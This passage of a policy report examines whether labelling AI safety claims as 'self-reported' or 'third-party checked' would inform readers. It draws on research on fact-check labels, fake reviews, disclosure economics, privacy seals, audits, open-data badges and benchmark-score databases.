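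probability that an unlabelled headline is true = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

The increase disappears if the fact-checkers also label the true headlines they examine. The unlabelled group then consists of 25 true and 25 false headlines, all unchecked, so the probability that an unlabelled headline is true returns to 0.50.

Pennycook and colleagues tested this reasoning in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines, and a control group saw no tags. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of tagged headlines by about 0.03 and raised that of untagged headlines by about 0.01. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people missed the tag or didn't understand it.

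The second experiment replaced the tag with a large red "FALSE" stamp. The 1,568 participants were social media users willing to share political content. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and the researchers told them that fact-checkers had examined 75 per cent. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on 12 headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on another 12. The table gives the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

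| Headline | No labels | Some "FALSE" labels | Some "FALSE" and some "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with label | – | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| False, without label | 29.8 | 36.2 | 26.9 |
| True, with label | – | – | 46.0 |
| True, without label | 40.9 | 44.5 | 35.2 |

The "FALSE" stamps sharply reduced sharing of the headlines that carried them, but they made people more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this side effect and slightly reversed it, but also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines.

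The researchers had told the second group that a headline without a stamp was either unchecked or true. Even so, 38.3 per cent of the group thought that the unstamped headlines had been checked and had passed, compared with 16.0 per cent in the group that also saw "TRUE". Explaining the labels does not remove this inference, which the labels themselves justify. If fact-checkers had examined 24 of the 32 headlines and stamped 12 as false, then 12 of the 20 without a stamp must have passed.

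The side effect matters most when fact-checkers are scarce. In the second experiment, a warning stamp cut the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and the lack of one raised it by 6.4 points. At those rates, warnings would increase the total sharing of false headlines if fact-checkers caught fewer than about 32 per cent of them. Pennycook and colleagues also put the threshold at about a third, but caution that the side effect may shrink if people think most headlines go unchecked.

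Other studies have not settled how common the implied truth effect is. Clayton and colleagues looked for it in May 2017 and found no statistically significant change in belief in untagged false headlines. But their estimates of 0.02 and 0.04 on a four-point scale were close to the 0.03 that Pennycook and colleagues found, and their sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. Altay and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, putting short comments by other users under four of six false posts about COVID-19. Belief in the uncorrected false posts rose by 0.04 points with simple comments and fell by 0.06 with comments that linked to a fact check, but neither change was significant. A stranger's comment also gives people less reason than a fact-checker's label to think that someone has checked all the posts.

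Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found something similar to the implied truth effect with AI labels. They asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with photographs or AI-generated images. Only some participants saw labels on the AI-generated images. Labels slightly helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI images, raising correct judgements from 82.1 to 84.9 per cent. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Overall, they were very slightly worse at separating true from false claims, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

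The label in that experiment showed how the image was made, but participants used it to judge whether the claim was true. Readers could make the same mistake with "third-party checked" and be reassured by an official-looking label even when the evaluator's finding was worrying. Of the participants who had seen the labels, 75.7 per cent wanted them on real social media, so a popular label is not necessarily a useful one.

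For AI safety claims, these results favour labelling every claim over marking only the doubtful ones or only the checked ones. If a system card marked ten claims as "self-reported" and left thirty unmarked, readers could reasonably assume that the thirty had been checked. Labelling every claim would prevent this within the document, but it would not cover what an executive says in an interview. The headline experiments did not test an equivalent of labelling every item, so this remedy rests more on reasoning than on the data.

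### What shoppers choose

People may accept a label and still behave as before. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), summarising research on AI-generated content, distinguishes labels that describe how a post was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only disclosed AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British experiment with a representative sample, similarly found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. A verification status also describes a process, so it may change what people think of a claim more than what they do about it.

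The best evidence on choices comes from product reviews. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) built an Amazon-style online shop and recruited 10,000 people representative of British adults. Each person picked one of five equally priced headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners. Some won the product they picked, which gave participants a reason to choose well. The consumer organisation Which? paid for the study and had already tested the products, rating one of the five a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy". Participants could not see these ratings.

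With genuine reviews, 10.5 per cent of people chose the Don't Buy product. Inflated star ratings raised this to about 16 per cent, and adding fake written reviews raised it to about 23 per cent. Adding an endorsement from the shop, similar to the "Amazon's Choice" badge, raised it to 24.7 per cent. In one version, some fake reviewers admitted to taking money and two praised a face cream on a page for a different product, but more than 21 per cent of people still chose the Don't Buy product.

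The fake reviews in the experiment carried fewer "verified purchase" marks than genuine reviews would, but they also had exaggerated language and suspicious dates, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the marks. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that shoppers will notice a missing mark and draw the right conclusion. If the same is true of people reading system cards, labeling a claim "self-reported" would be safer than only omitting the "third-party checked" label.

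A final group saw the same page as the endorsement group, with a banner at the top that warned of fake reviews and gave tips for spotting them. The share choosing the Don't Buy product fell by 5.8 percentage points, to 18.9 per cent. Akesson and colleagues estimate that the banner undid about 44 per cent of the financial harm from the fake reviews. Like the general warning about headlines, however, it did not help people identify what was good. It did not lead more people to the Best Buy, and most of those it steered away from the Don't Buy product chose a mediocre one.

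Akesson and colleagues' banner did better than the one in the British government research that BEUC cites. This may be because it gave shoppers instructions, while the other banner only described the website's own efforts. Akesson and colleagues' banner told people to read the comments and not rely on stars alone, and those who saw it were less likely to say they had based their choice on the stars.

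Fake reviews had much less influence on people who said they did not trust reviews on Amazon. But general distrust hurts honest sellers, whose good reviews count for less. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of purchased reviews on Amazon, models deception and distrust together and concludes that fake reviews reduce consumer welfare and shift sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones.

### Insurers, regulators and journalists

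Most of these experiments recruited members of the public, who will rarely open a system card. The main users of AI labels may be insurers, corporate buyers, regulators and journalists, and there are reasons to expect them to interpret the labels more accurately.

Readers with more at stake have more reason to look into how a claim was verified. Suppose an insurer would lose £1 million if a developer's claim about its safeguards proved unsound. In the earlier example, the insurer's expected loss would be £100,000 if the strict checker had passed the claim and £400,000 if the lenient one had. The £300,000 difference easily justifies spending a few days finding out who the checker was and what it examined. An ordinary chatbot user would gain almost nothing from the same effort.

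Professionals also learn the vocabulary. A loan officer who reads accountants' reports every week will soon know that a review involves less work than an audit, and can ask the company for more evidence if a review is not enough. The finding that students benefited from a definition of "preprint" is modest evidence that background knowledge helps.

Experience alone may not be enough, though. In the fake-review experiment, people who used Amazon more than once a month were more susceptible to fake reviews than those who used it less. The frequent users spent about 30 seconds less on the task and relied more on star ratings. One possible explanation is that shoppers rarely find out that a review was fake, so they don't learn from the mistake. A bank, by contrast, eventually finds out when a borrower cannot pay. Professional readers of AI safety claims are currently closer to the shoppers, because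 a claim can be unsound for years without anything happening to reveal it.

Professionals can be careless too, as ENERGY STAR showed when it approved a petrol-powered alarm clock. A regulator with hundreds of pages to read might see "third-party checked" and move on without examining the claim.

Most people will hear about a safety claim through journalists. The Publication Plan describes research in which disclosing that a study was a preprint affected readers less than the wider framing of the article did. Readers found findings more trustworthy when the article used definitive language than when it used hedged language. A reporter who sees the label "self-reported" in a system card can write "the company says its model cannot help build a weapon" without mentioning the label. That wording might make readers suitably cautious even if they don't know the label exists. An experiment that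 showed readers the system card itself would miss this effect.

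## How those who make claims respond to labels

Labels may change what companies do before any reader sees a claim. A developer that must show the verification status of each claim could pay for more outside checks, submit only the claims most likely to pass, or publish less. Economic theory gives a reason to expect more checks even without a law, but the argument depends on how readers react when a developer doesn't disclose a claim's status.

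### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the argument now called unravelling. Suppose the quality of claims is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each claimant knows its own claim's quality and can prove that quality for free but can't fake the proof. Suppose also that readers value an unproven claim at the average quality of all unproven claims.

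If claims range evenly in quality from 0 to 100 and no one offers proof, readers value every claim at 50. Anyone whose claim is above 50 then gains by proving its quality. The remaining unproven claims lie between 0 and 50, so readers value them at 25, and anyone above 25 now gains from proof. This continues until only the claimant with the worst claim has no reason to offer proof. Readers can then treat silence as an admission of low quality, and a compulsory "self-reported" label would add nothing.

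Checks on AI models are not free, however. Suppose a check costs 10, measured on the same scale, and call the quality at which a claimant is indifferent t. With a check, that claimant ends up with t − 10. Without one, readers value its claim at the average of everything between 0 and t, which is t / 2. So:

t − 10 = t / 2, which gives t = 20

Claimants whose claims are worth more than 20 pay 10 for a check. Those whose claims are worth less than 20 stay silent, and readers value their claims at 10. A claimant whose claim is worth 30 is left with 20 after paying, which is more than the 10 from staying silent, while one whose claim is worth 15 would be left with only 5.

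For any cost c below 50, the threshold is 2c. If a check costs 40, it is worth buying only for claimants above 80, and readers should value those who stay silent at 40. An unchecked claim should therefore worry readers much more if a check would have been cheap. A developer that leaves its multiple-choice quiz score unchecked looks worse than one that has not paid biologists to spend weeks attacking its model, because rerunning the quiz takes little effort.

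The same arithmetic suggests why developers might not set up a labelling scheme themselves. If nobody could check anything, readers would value every claim at 50. If checks were available for 10, a claimant at 55 would have to pay and would be left with 45. Everyone below 60, which is most claimants, would be worse off than with no checks.

### Readers who are too trusting

Unravelling also requires readers to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game in which senders had private information and receivers had to act whether or not the senders disclosed it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, much as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent.

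Receivers' actions largely matched their stated beliefs, so carelessness alone does not explain their mistake. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers made the mistake when they did not get repeated feedback, and readers of system cards normally don't get it either. If anything, the game was easier than real life, because its players only had to interpret an omission, while a reader of a 300-page document first has to notice it.

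Trusting readers change the threshold. Suppose a share n of readers ignore silence and value every unchecked claim at 50, while the rest reason correctly. The equation becomes:

t − 10 = (1 − n) × t / 2 + n × 50

| Share of readers who ignore silence | Claimants who pay for a check | Average value readers put on silent claims | True average of silent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Those above 20 | 10 | 10 |
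| A quarter | Those above 36 | 26 | 18 |
| Half | Those above 47 | 37 | 23 |
| All | Those above 60 | 50 | 30 |

When half of readers are too trusting, claimants between 20 and 47 stop paying for checks because they earn more by staying silent than by proving their claims.

This is the strongest theoretical case for making developers mark unchecked claims. Trusting readers learn from a "self-reported" label what other readers had already worked out. If the label reduced the share of trusting readers from a half to a quarter, the threshold would fall from 47 to 36, and about a tenth of all claimants would start paying for checks voluntarily. A VoxEU column on the experiment similarly concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

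The argument depends on the label changing readers' minds, which the disclaimer on American food supplements mostly failed to do. If readers skip the words "self-reported", claimants have no more reason to pay for a check than they would without the label.

### When the worst claimants want the label most

So far the check has been perfect. When checks are lax, a label can attract exactly the claimants that readers should avoid.

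TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million popular websites. He judged them using data from the company SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems checked for junk mail and spyware by signing up with single-use email addresses and installing downloads on test computers. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without it.

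Sites with downloads or sign-up forms can fail such tests in more ways than simple pages can, and their owners may also be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore compared only sites with these features, and those with the seal still did worse.

Part of the gap arose because TRUSTe had rules about privacy policies but did not restrict how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and an address entered there received 485 emails a week. A site could therefore fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies that ordinary users took TRUSTe's seal as a general sign of good business practice.

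TRUSTe's checks also seem to have been weak. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and charged up to $7,999 a year. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. The FTC (2015), the American consumer protection agency, later settled a case alleging that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. Most of that period came after Edelman's data, but the allegation still casts doubt on TRUSTe's account of its own rigour.

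Lax checking can make a label worthless, but the label becomes a bad sign only if people making unsound claims are also keener to apply. In the earlier example of 100 sound and 100 unsound claims, suppose that claimants request checks for 20 of the sound claims and 60 of the unsound ones. The lenient checker, which passes 90 per cent of sound claims and 60 per cent of unsound ones, would label 18 sound claims and 36 unsound ones. Only a third of labelled claims would be sound, compared with half of all claims. Given the same applications, the strict checker would label 18 sound claims and 6 unsound ones, so three quarters of its labelled claims would be sound.

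BBBOnLine, a rival seal, was closer to the strict checker. It evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own rules. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy, although that is too few for a statistically reliable comparison with other sites. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued just 631 certificates, and eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

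A lax seal can survive for years if users are slow to learn. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, judging by their later behaviour. By January 2006, 3.4 per cent of 1,554 certified sites were untrustworthy, though that count includes sites outside the main comparison. Edelman suggests that the respectable early members gave the seal a reputation that later members could benefit from. The first AI evaluators to work with developers could likewise build trust in the phrase "third-party checked" that less careful evaluators later use up.

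### Companies that choose an audit

Most private companies in the United States do not have to get their accounts audited, but some pay for an audit anyway. Minnis's doctoral dissertation, *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (2010), found that audited firms paid on average 0.64 percentage points less interest than unaudited ones. Lenders also gave more weight to audited figures when setting the rate, with good reason, because audited profits better predicted a firm's cash flow the following year. In Sweden, *Do audited firms have a lower cost of debt?* (Huq, Hartwig and Rudholm, 2022) estimated a saving of 0.47 percentage points.

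Part of an audit's value may come from a company's choice to have one. Britain stopped requiring audits for many small companies in 2004. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, found that companies which kept their audits received better credit ratings, even though they had also been audited the year before. The amount of checking had not changed, but lenders could now see which companies wanted it. Companies that dropped their audits lost both the check and this favourable signal, and they received worse ratings.

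Lennox's own account of the research, ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, reports that 3,440 of the 5,139 companies kept the audit in the first year. The companies that dropped it had been paying an average of £4,270, against £5,680 for those that kept it, and the difference remained after accounting for company size. They had apparently been buying the cheapest audit the law would accept. If every AI safety claim needed an outside check, some developers might also buy the cheapest one allowed, and readers could no longer tell them from developers that wanted a serious check.

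In *Real effects of the audit choice*, Kausar, Shroff and White (2016) used another natural experiment and found that once lenders and investors could see that a firm had chosen an audit, the firm borrowed more, invested more and performed better. The effects were stronger for firms that had been short of finance.

Some of the evidence is unfavourable. Ichev, Koren and colleagues (2026), in *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*, studied 7,420 small firms that were free to go without an audit, and found that audited firms paid about 1.7 percentage points more interest. They conclude that riskier firms choose audits because they would otherwise struggle to borrow at all. As in Edelman's findings, the weaker applicants wanted the check. But the lenders seem to have recognised the risk and charged for it, while visitors to a website with a TRUSTe seal had no such protection.

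Audits usually come out better than the TRUSTe seal for several reasons. An auditor examines the figures that a lender cares about, whereas TRUSTe mostly took a site's word on a narrower subject than its visitors had in mind. Lenders also risk their own money and can ask for more documents. Finally, the studies answer somewhat different questions. Minnis tries to isolate the value of an audit by removing the differences between firms that choose audits and firms that don't. Edelman's main comparison keeps the corresponding differences between sites, because a shopper who sees a seal has to deal with whichever sites applied for it.

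Nobody knows which AI developers would most want outside checks. A developer with a good reputation may have little to gain from one, while a developer under public criticism could gain a lot. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. This would help in either case, because a label still counts in a claim's favor as long as unsound claims usually fail the check.

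### Do badges make scientists share their data?

A label does more good if it improves people's behavior than if it only publicizes what they would have done anyway. The best evidence on whether labels improve behavior comes from open-data badges, which scientific journals print on articles whose authors have put their data in a public archive.

*Psychological Science* introduced badges for open practices in January 2014. Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016), in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, examined 2,478 articles in that journal and four others without badges. The share of *Psychological Science* articles that reported open data rose from 2.5 per cent before the badges to 22.8 per cent afterwards, and reached 39.4 per cent in the first half of 2015. In the other journals, it fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per cent.

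The badges were also informative. All 46 articles with a badge had data where they said it was, and the data seemed complete for 38. Another 18 articles in the journal pointed to data online but had no badge. The data existed for 14 of these and seemed complete for 7. Readers could rely on the badge, though this may be because careful authors were more likely to apply for one.

It is less certain that the badges caused the increase. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* (Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, 2018) reports Hilda Bastian's criticism that *Psychological Science* made four other changes in the same year. The paper's own study, of the journal *Biostatistics*, found that badges were associated with an increase of only 7.6 percentage points in data sharing and no clear change in code sharing.

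In a later trial, *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) emailed researchers who had submitted 160 papers then under review at the medical journal. Every email contained information about data sharing, and a randomly chosen half also offered a badge for it. After exclusions, mostly of papers that the journal rejected, 2 of the 57 papers in the badge group and 2 of the 54 in the other group had openly shared data.

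If the 57 had shared data at the rate *Psychological Science* reached after introducing badges, about 13 would have done so. An effect that large therefore looks unlikely at *BMJ Open*, but the trial was too small to rule out a more modest one. The low numbers are more striking because all the authors had volunteered for the study and were probably more interested in sharing data than most.

Rowhani-Farid and colleagues point out that patients' medical data are harder to publish than most psychological data, and that psychologists were already more concerned about openness. Brian Nosek, who worked on the earlier study, suggested to them that badges need stronger support from the journal. *Psychological Science* had displayed them on its articles, on its website and in weekly emails, whereas authors in the trial received a single offer. The trial compared authors within one journal, so it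 could not measure a change in what the whole journal expects of people.

Together, the studies suggest that a badge may speed up a change researchers in a field already want, but that offering one to individuals does little by itself. That is not encouraging for voluntary AI labels, because developers publish their own system cards and have no editor to set expectations.

### Ways around a label

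A developer can avoid the label "self-reported" in cheaper ways than getting a thorough outside check. Researchers have seen some of these in other fields, but others are only predictions.

**Checking only the easy claims.** The threshold example predicts that even honest developers will do this, because cheap checks are worth buying for more claims than expensive ones. There is good evidence of it elsewhere. TRUSTe required sites to let people unsubscribe from emails, which federal law already required, and brokers of fake reviews have reviewers buy the product to earn the "verified" mark. Open-data badges have a similar limit. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues needed three minutes on average to confirm that a dataset existed. In *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) tried to recompute the results of 25 articles that had earned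 the badge. *Incentivising research data sharing*, a review of the literature, reports that they succeeded for nine without help and for six more with help from the authors, but could not fully reproduce the other ten. The main obstacle was unclear reporting of the methods, so the failures do not show that the results were wrong.

None of the studies reviewed here measures whether AI developers choose easy claims for outside checks. A developer that did could truthfully advertise that outsiders had checked eight of its ten claims, even if the two unchecked claims concerned weapons.

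Developers might reword their claims so that no label applies. For example, a developer might replace "the model cannot meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon" with "we designed the model with biological safety in mind". The second sentence sounds reassuring but contains little that anyone could check, so the developer could argue that it needs no label. This is mostly a prediction, but regulators have prepared for something like it, as the European Commission did by interpreting "consumer reviews" broadly.

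The closest observed behaviour comes from *BMJ Open*, which requires every research article to include a data sharing statement. In both groups of the trial, 56 per cent of papers stated that the data were available on request. This wording meets the journal's requirement but commits authors to very little, and Kidwell and colleagues cite research showing that such requests often go unanswered. But the badge offer did not change how authors worded these statements, so this is not evidence that a label causes rewording.

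AI developers may drop a claim rather than publish it with an unflattering label, but this too remains a prediction. The senders in Jin and colleagues' game withheld bad news, and a third of the British companies gave up their audits as soon as they could. These cases show people avoiding disclosure or a check when they expect to gain by doing so, but neither shows a company withdrawing a claim because of the label it would have to carry.

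Withholding results would be the most harmful of the three responses. A developer's own test of whether its model deceives users is useful even if nobody else has repeated it, and readers would lose that information if the developer decided that publishing nothing looked better than publishing a result marked "self-reported". A duty to label claims cannot prevent this on its own, because it applies only to claims that developers choose to publish.

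## How much of what AI developers report has been checked by others

Nobody appears to have counted how many safety claims in system cards outsiders have checked. The closest evidence comes from a large database of test scores, two audits of published claims, and several studies of what developers disclose. Much of this evidence concerns tests that outsiders ran for their own purposes, or claims that could be checked in principle, so the headline percentages are easy to misread.

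### Who reported 102,000 test scores

By June 2026, the *Evaluation Cards* project had built a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from 30 organisations, partly through leaderboards (public rankings of models by test score).

The project tags a result "first-party" if the developer reported it and "third-party" if somebody else did. A "collaborative" tag is presumably for tests that a developer and an outsider ran together, although the researchers describe the current results as coming only from the first two groups. METR's work inside OpenAI seems to belong under the "collaborative" tag.

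Although the tag resembles a verification label, it relies on whoever submits a result to state their relationship to the developer, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. An evaluator the developer chose and paid could call itself third-party, and the tag would not show the payment. The tag also records where a score came from, not whether anyone has checked it. If a university tests a model on a benchmark the developer never mentioned, the result is third-party but doesn't confirm or contradict any of the developer's claims.

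The study's best-known figure is that 98.2 per cent of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark in its database have results from only one party. That party is usually someone other than the developer, so the figure does not mean that 98 per cent of what developers report is unchecked. Developer-only results are most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1 per cent) and general benchmarks (12.5 per cent).

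The share of results that have been checked depends on which results are counted. The database has scores for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Only outsiders reported a score for 383 of them, only the developer did for 6, and both did for 12. Two thirds of the 18 models with a developer's score therefore also have one from an outsider. That share is probably lower for most tests, because MMLU-Pro is popular and easy to run. Across the whole database, the researchers compared 180 pairs that had results from both a developer and an outsider, less than 0.4 per cent of all pairs. It would be more useful to know what share those 180 make up of the pairs that developers reported, but the headline findings do not include that figure.

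### Four percentages with different denominators

Some of the study's main percentages are shares of model-benchmark pairs, and others are shares of individual scores. The two counts differ because some benchmarks produce several scores, such as one for algebra and another for geometry.

| Finding | Out of what | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5 per cent lack a setting needed to rerun the test | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and specific score | 48,700 |
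| 98.2 per cent have one reporter only | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 49,000 |
| 7.2 per cent contain a gap above the threshold | About 900 pairs with more than one reporter | 65 |
| 51.9 per cent have a gap above the threshold | 181 groups in which several organisations report the same score | 94 |

The last two rows describe the same disagreements. About 900 pairs have more than one reporter, but the database contains only 181 groups of scores that the researchers could compare directly. At least 700 of the pairs therefore had no directly comparable scores, and the 7.2 per cent figure counts them as if the reporters agreed. The 51.9 per cent figure is a better guide to how often organisations disagree when their scores can be compared.

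The 181 groups are a tiny and non-random part of the database, so they do not show that half of all AI test scores are wrong. Several organisations are more likely to test the same model if it is well known. The threshold is also crude, because it flags any gap larger than 5 per cent of the scale (five points on a test scored from 0 to 100) without accounting for chance. On a test of 20 questions, two unlucky answers would exceed it.

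### Why the safety figure is less reassuring than it looks

On safety benchmarks, only 0.8 per cent of results come from the developer alone. This figure does not show whether outsiders have checked any of the developers' claims, because the other results could all come from outsiders alone.

Suppose an outside laboratory runs a public test for toxic language on 992 models, and eight developers each report a score for one other model that nobody else has tested. Scores reported only by developers make up 8 of the 1,000, or 0.8 per cent, but nobody has checked any of the developers' eight claims.

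The database mostly covers benchmarks that an outsider can obtain and run on a released model. Many of the safety claims in system cards are based instead on private tests, red-teaming and judgements about real attackers, which the database mostly leaves out.

Even the boundary of the safety category is uncertain. The researchers had an AI model sort the benchmarks into subjects by name alone, then reviewed and corrected the results. Their "safety" category covered only tests of subjects like toxic content and avoiding harm, plus several cybersecurity tests. A virology quiz that a developer uses to judge weapons risk could easily be classed under natural sciences.

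*Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the database, calls a company's safety score "a claim, not an audited fact" and warns that a missing result is not evidence of safety. It also advises readers to look at each subject separately. In its example, 31 per cent of a leading model's results came from the developer and 69 per cent from others, but some subjects had results from only one side. A buyer who saw only the overall split could wrongly assume that outsiders had tested the model on the subject the buyer cared about.

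### When two testers get different scores

For some models, the database contains widely different scores on the same benchmark. Three organisations report scores between 84.7 and 98.9 per cent for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The difference is 71 problems, far too many to attribute to chance. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reports 20.9 per cent for Llama 3.2, while the research organisation Arcadia Impact reports 61.8 per cent.

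The organisations named in these examples are all outsiders, so neither gap shows that OpenAI or Meta exaggerated. Because outsiders' scores can differ from each other, an outside score that differs from the developer's is weak evidence of dishonesty by itself.

Scores can differ for many innocent reasons. Testers choose how many worked examples to include in the prompt, how random the model's answers may be, and how long an answer it may give. If a model needs 5,000 words to solve a hard problem and the tester cuts it off after 4,000, it gets no credit. Testers may also have used different versions of the model. Llama 3.2, for example, comes in several sizes, and two organisations that tested different ones would get different results. The researchers caution that ambiguous names can lead the database to treat separate benchmarks as one, which would create false disagreements.

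The lowest MATH-500 score came from LLM Stats, which the paper elsewhere describes as a leaderboard aggregator. Aggregators collect scores from other sources, so LLM Stats may not have run the test itself.

Someone would have to repeat the developer's test as the developer ran it to distinguish an honest difference from misreporting. Suppose a developer reports 90 per cent and an outsider gets 80. If the outsider switches to the developer's settings and the score rises to 90, the developer reported its result accurately, though it may have picked unusually favourable settings. If the score stays at 80, the developer may have made a mistake, tested another version of the model, or published the best of several attempts. Finding out which would usually require records of the developer's own test.

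Readers can rarely get even as far as the second test. For ordinary benchmarks, *Evaluation Cards* requires only the randomness setting, which is missing from 93.9 per cent of the combinations, and the maximum answer length, which is missing from 95.6 per cent. For the 180 pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 per cent of them.

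Some of this information may exist but be missing from the database. The median benchmark has only 3 of the 28 documentation fields that the project looks for (10.7 per cent). But the project fills in most of those fields from automatically written summaries, and it has matched summaries to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The low median therefore partly reflects the project's own unfinished work, and the figure for missing settings could be too high for similar reasons.

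If a developer trained its model on the test questions, the score will be inflated, and an outsider who repeats the test will get the same inflated score. A score correctly labeled "independently reproduced" could therefore still mislead readers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it examined adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

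### Claims that a reader could check

Two papers presented at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, looked at published claims one by one. Both measured whether the published information was good enough to assess a claim, but not whether anyone had assessed it.

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers. The audit used a six-item checklist to judge whether a reader could validate each claim from the information released with it. About 13 of the claims (21 per cent) passed. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what a checker would need. The audit was a trial of the method, and its sample was small. Even if the 61 claims had been a random sample, the share of all such claims that would pass could plausibly be anywhere from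 about 13 to 33 per cent.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded how well 412 claims were supported, using a three-point scale that followed OECD principles. Overall, 38.1 per cent were well supported and 20.1 per cent were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated. The remaining 45.6 per cent of safety claims had some support, but not enough for the top grade.

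The two results look similar but measure different things. A developer could support a claim with a detailed account of a private test, which might satisfy a reader who wants evidence but would not let anyone repeat the work. That claim might score higher on Mahule's scale than a bare claim about a public benchmark that anybody could run in an afternoon, but lower on Chaudhury's.

The samples differ as well. Mahule took claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many companies' models. Because outsiders produce the HELM reports, the 26.3 per cent figure covers more than what developers say about themselves. It may also not hold for the long system cards that leading developers publish with new models.

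*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper, found that companies' reported results were often too vague to inform policy and that their methods were not standardised. If a company reports only that risk was "low", a second laboratory has no number to reproduce, even if the original test was sound.

Readers may be able to check a claim that no outsider has checked. For example, a developer might publish its questions, prompts and scoring software, but nobody might run them. Outsiders can also check claims that readers cannot. METR checked Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage by reading the full version, which ordinary readers cannot do. A status label would mark the first claim as self-reported and the second as third-party checked, even though readers could test only the first themselves. The low scores in these two audits show that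 readers usually have to rely on somebody else's check, because the published material is not enough for their own. The scores do not measure how many claims outsiders have checked in private.

### What companies disclose about outside testing

Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 indicators of transparency, several of which concern outside checks. These include whether a company discloses who tested the model before release and whether it publishes the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. The researchers found that companies generally disclose tests of abilities and risks but give limited detail about methods and involve outsiders to a limited extent. Only some let outsiders test their models before release.

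The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two scores are not directly comparable, so the drop is not clear evidence of growing secrecy. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several others harder. Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports on themselves, some of which included information they had never published before. In 2025, only 7 of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted submitted one. The researchers compiled reports on another six from public sources, so those reports left out anything the companies had kept private.

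Some of the decline in transparency is clearly real. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta did not release a technical report for its main model, Llama 4.

Companies that mainly sell to other businesses were considerably more open than those that mainly serve consumers, possibly because business customers ask more questions before they buy. IBM scored highest, at 95, while leading developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored in the middle. The index covers models current in May 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI brought evaluators into their offices, so it may understate how much outside testing these companies now allow. More recent documents still differ in whether they name the outside evaluators. Anthropic named METR for Claude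 Fable 5.1, but Google did not name those for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Where outsiders can help and where they can't

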